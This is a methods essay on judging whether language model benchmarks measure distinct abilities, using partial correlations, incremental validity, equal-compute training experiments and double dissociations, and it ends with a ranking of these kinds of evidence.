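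These correlations are the same as those for the spelling and planning tests. Those two tests shared no ability, and the adjusted correlation of 0.46 was too high. The two tests here share an ability completely, and the adjustment has cut their correlation from 0.81 to 0.46. No analysis of these three correlations can tell the two cases apart.

*Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* uses diet and blood pressure to show that two different causal situations can produce identical correlations. A third variable might cause both of the others, or it might be a step through which one affects the other. Researchers use the same statistical test in both situations, so they have to decide which one they are in from what they know about the causes.

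There is strong evidence that training builds abilities in language models. Kearns argues for statistical models in which scale affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, which is more realistic than treating compute as a nuisance variable that distorts the scores. A low partial correlation is therefore weak evidence against a test.

### Compute or a general score

Researchers can also control for a general capability score, such as a model's average across many other benchmarks. This shows whether two tests share something that most benchmarks don't measure, while controlling for compute shows whether they share something that extra compute doesn't explain.

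The invented planning and recall tests from the previous section illustrate the difference. General ability accounted for 35% of the variance in each test's scores, and the particular ability it tested accounted for another 35%. Suppose that compute accounts for half of the variance in general ability and affects the scores only through general ability.

| Pair of tests | Nothing removed | Compute removed | General ability removed |
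|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and planning, different formats | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Planning and recall, same format | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| Planning and recall, different formats | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0 |

After controlling for compute, planning and recall still correlate at 0.21 when tested in different formats, even though they share only general ability. Some models have better general ability than their compute would predict, perhaps because of better data, and they do well on both tests. A correlation that remains after controlling for compute can therefore come from general ability. Controlling for general ability reduces this correlation to zero, but a method effect of 0.23 remains between tests in the same format.

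Researchers can also control for a general score when they don't know the compute. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) does this within single training runs. As a model trains on one task, its scores on several unfamiliar test sets tend to rise together because it is getting better at the task, so the paper controls for performance on the original task before correlating those scores. Wang and colleagues similarly controlled for their knowledge composite, and AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of harmful compliance across 19 models.

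A general score should leave out the tests being compared, or the calculation will remove part of each test from itself. The score also contains measurement error, which has the same effect as error in compute. If most of its benchmarks involve reasoning, controlling for it will remove much of what a reasoning test is supposed to measure.

### Predicting an outside result

A capability score has incremental validity if it improves predictions of some outside result beyond what other available measures can do. For a planning benchmark, those other measures should include both compute and a general score. A good test could work like this:

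1. Give every model the same 200 scheduling jobs from real firms. Managers who don't know which model wrote a schedule decide whether they could use it. The outcome is each model's share of usable schedules.
2. Predict that share from log compute and a general score that contains no planning tests. This is the baseline.
3. Add the planning score and predict the share again, using the same method.
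4. Fit both versions on some model families and test them on families that were left out. Holding out single models isn't enough, because a close relative in the fitting data would make the prediction too easy.
5. Compare the errors on the held-out families, using a minimum improvement chosen in advance.

Suppose the share of usable schedules has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across models and the baseline explains 70% of its variance. The typical error is then about 11 points. If the planning score has a partial correlation of 0.3 with the outcome, it explains 9% of the remaining variance and reduces the typical error by about half a point. That reduction could still matter to a firm that makes thousands of schedules, but it would be hard to detect.

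In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% power took about 80 cases when the control variable was measured without error, 180 when its reliability was 0.8, and about 1,200 when its reliability was 0.4. Models from the same family are not independent, as the simulated cases were. A panel of 30 models is therefore too small for this test unless the planning score adds a great deal beyond the control variable.

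With a large panel, false positives become the bigger danger. Westfall and Yarkoni considered two measures of the same construct, each with a reliability of 0.8, where the construct correlated at 0.5 with the outcome. With 300 cases, both measures appeared to be independently useful in an ordinary regression more than 65% of the time. For the same reason, two noisy planning tests could seem to measure different abilities.

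### What recent studies have tried

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, directly tested incremental validity. They asked whether scores on machine-translated versions of MMLU help predict scores on tests written in the local language, after controlling for model size and scores on Belebele, a reading test. Across 29 models and five Nordic and Baltic languages, the translated scores clearly helped in four of the seven comparisons. Two results were marginal and one was null.

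The largest improvement was on Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing questions. Adding the translated MMLU score explained another 12.8 percentage points of the variance, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 25.3. For SwedishFacts, which asks about Swedish people and events, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.242). This pattern would be expected if the translated MMLU measures academic knowledge and not familiarity with Sweden. But SwedishFacts was the only test without multiple-choice answers, so the difference could be due to the format.

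Parameter count and one reading test are rough controls, so some of the improvement could still come from general ability. Thellmann and colleagues partly addressed this by adding English MMLU scores as another control and found the same overall pattern. A more basic limitation is that the outcome was another benchmark, which shares many of the same influences.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) used 96 model configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks to predict scores on each of the four benchmarks that measure paid work, such as GDPval. Release timing and scale explained 46% of the variance. The average of the other 11 benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors calculated from those 11 explained 81%.

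A general score predicted results far better than timing and scale did, and a few extra factors helped slightly. Using three factors gave a statistically clear improvement with the linear methods that fitted best, but made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees. The factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. The result therefore supports more than one dimension of ability, but it is not evidence of a special ability for paid work. Zhu also left the other work benchmarks among the predictors, and notes that withholding all four at once would have been a sharper test.

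He also removed release date from every score, though he notes that this removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points. Training compute was available for only 58 of the models.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses a better outcome measure. It compares models' predictions of how much money new ventures would raise with what happened. It then examines which benchmark scores correlate with better predictions, and concludes that the kind of expert reasoning tested by Humanity's Last Exam "appears to drive" foresight. This conclusion is too strong for an analysis the paper calls exploratory. The analysis did not include compute as a predictor, and more compute might improve both exam scores and venture predictions.

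Small panels are another obstacle. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a test based on simulated worlds with several agents, compares its own score and a general index from Artificial Analysis with the same forecasting results. One of its panels had only four matched models, which can be ordered in 24 ways. Even a perfect match would therefore have a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so no result could have been significant. The combined panels, with ten distinct models, gave a correlation of 0.73 between the benchmark's score and forecasting.

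None of these studies tests a named ability against compute and a general score together, with an outcome from ordinary work.

### Models with equal compute

Experiments avoid many of these problems because researchers decide how the models differ. Released models vary in compute, data, design and release date all at once. In an experiment, researchers can keep everything except the training data the same.

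In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models with 25 data mixtures, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. Every full run used 100 tokens per parameter, so fully trained models of the same size also had the same compute. If two benchmarks rank the 25 mixtures similarly at one size, differences in compute can't be the reason. But one mixture might be better for everything, so the correlation could still reflect a general effect of data quality.

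The more useful comparisons are between mixtures that differ in one kind of data. Several of the mixtures are versions of the Dolma 1.7 collection, including one without code and another without code or mathematics. If a coding benchmark measures an ability specific to coding, removing code should lower its scores much more than scores on everyday knowledge. Magnusson and colleagues built the models to find low-compute ways of choosing training data, but they released the models, so other researchers can run new benchmarks on them.

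For some mixtures, scores on most tasks varied between repeated runs with different seeds, with a standard deviation of up to two percentage points even at the largest size. With a standard deviation of two points and three runs of each of two mixtures, the average scores would have to differ by about 4.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant. With only one run per mixture, researchers could easily mistake random variation between seeds for an effect of the data.

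It is unclear how well such results apply to much larger models. The biggest models in *DataDecide* have about a billion parameters and were trained with up to 7 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/9,000 of the compute used for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Rankings of the data mixtures at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two mixtures would do better at a billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons, so the effects of data were fairly stable over that range. But some abilities may not appear in models this small.

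### Before and after training

Training an existing model further is an experiment that needs less compute. In an extreme version, *DV-Lens* (2026) fine-tuned six models on the answers to five benchmarks. The models rose in the benchmark rankings, but their rankings on DV-Complexity, the paper's own measure, hardly changed. So benchmark scores can rise without DV-Complexity rising. It is less clear that DV-Complexity measures ability, because a measure that hardly responds to any training would also have stayed the same.

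A double dissociation deals with that objection. The idea comes from the study of brain injuries, where one patient may lose the ability to speak but still understand speech, while another has the opposite problem. For language models, one kind of training should raise score A but not B, and another should raise B but not A. Here is an invented example:

| Model | Planning score | Recall score |
|---|---|---|
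| Starting model | 40% | 40% |
| After training on planning problems | 55% | 41% |
| After equal training on facts | 41% | 54% |

A single ability can't easily explain this. If one ability determined both scores, and more of it never lowered either, then the kind of training that raised it at least as much as the other did should have produced at least as large a gain on both tests, but neither kind did. Compute can't explain the difference either, because both kinds of training used the same amount.

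Researchers already have methods for choosing training data to suit a particular test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring documents by how closely they resemble benchmark questions and keeping a fixed share of tokens, by default the top 10%, to make comparisons fair. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) describes selecting data separately for each benchmark or language. A team could use either method to select one dataset for planning and another for recall, train a model on each with equal compute, and give both models both tests.

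The team would still have to check that the training worked as intended. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) reports only a weak, non-significant correlation (0.112) between the gain from fine-tuning and an automatic measure of how similar the training data was to the test. The measure was crude, but the result shows that data that looks relevant may not help much.

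The main weakness of these experiments is that training can make a model more familiar with a type of question without improving the ability behind it. Wang and Heckel found that models' rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more similar after every model had practiced a little on each. A team could therefore get a double dissociation between two tests of the same ability by training on two question formats. To rule this out, the team should measure each ability with new tests in formats that neither kind of training used.

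Even a convincing double dissociation shows only that training can change two abilities separately. The two abilities may still rise together in released models, because developers work on both. The experiment also doesn't show that the planning score predicts how useful a model's schedules will be.

### Ranking the evidence

This ranking orders the evidence for the claim that a score measures a distinct ability, from strongest to weakest. It assumes that each study is well run and large enough.

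| Evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|
| 1. A double dissociation that also appears on new tests in other formats | Something narrower than the named ability, such as one kind of planning problem |
| 2. Better prediction of an outside result than compute and a general score give together | Errors in compute or the general score |
| 3. Targeted training, at equal compute, that moves one score but not another | Practice with the question type, or a second test that hardly responds to training |
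| 4. Higher correlations with tests of the same ability than with other tests, across several formats | Developers who prepare for whole groups of similar tests |
| 5. A correlation that remains after removing compute | Errors in compute, data quality or general ability |
| 6. A correlation with compute, model size or release date | Almost anything that improves as developers train better models |

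How the first two rank depends on the purpose. A firm choosing a model to write schedules should care more about the second, because a score that predicts usable schedules is useful to the firm whatever the score measures. A double dissociation is better evidence for a claim about what a score measures, because the researchers caused the differences themselves.

The fourth kind of evidence ranks above the fifth because it involves several comparisons, each of which could fail. A partial correlation is a single number, and a plausible error in the compute figures can change it from zero to 0.46. It is more convincing when it holds across a range of assumed reliabilities and after removing a general score.

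Correlations with compute or release date rank last as evidence because many different scores have them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that its capability scale correlates at 0.880 with release date across 757 models, which is about as strong as such correlations get. The paper lists this as a check its scale passed, but adds that "almost any competent capability measure would pass".
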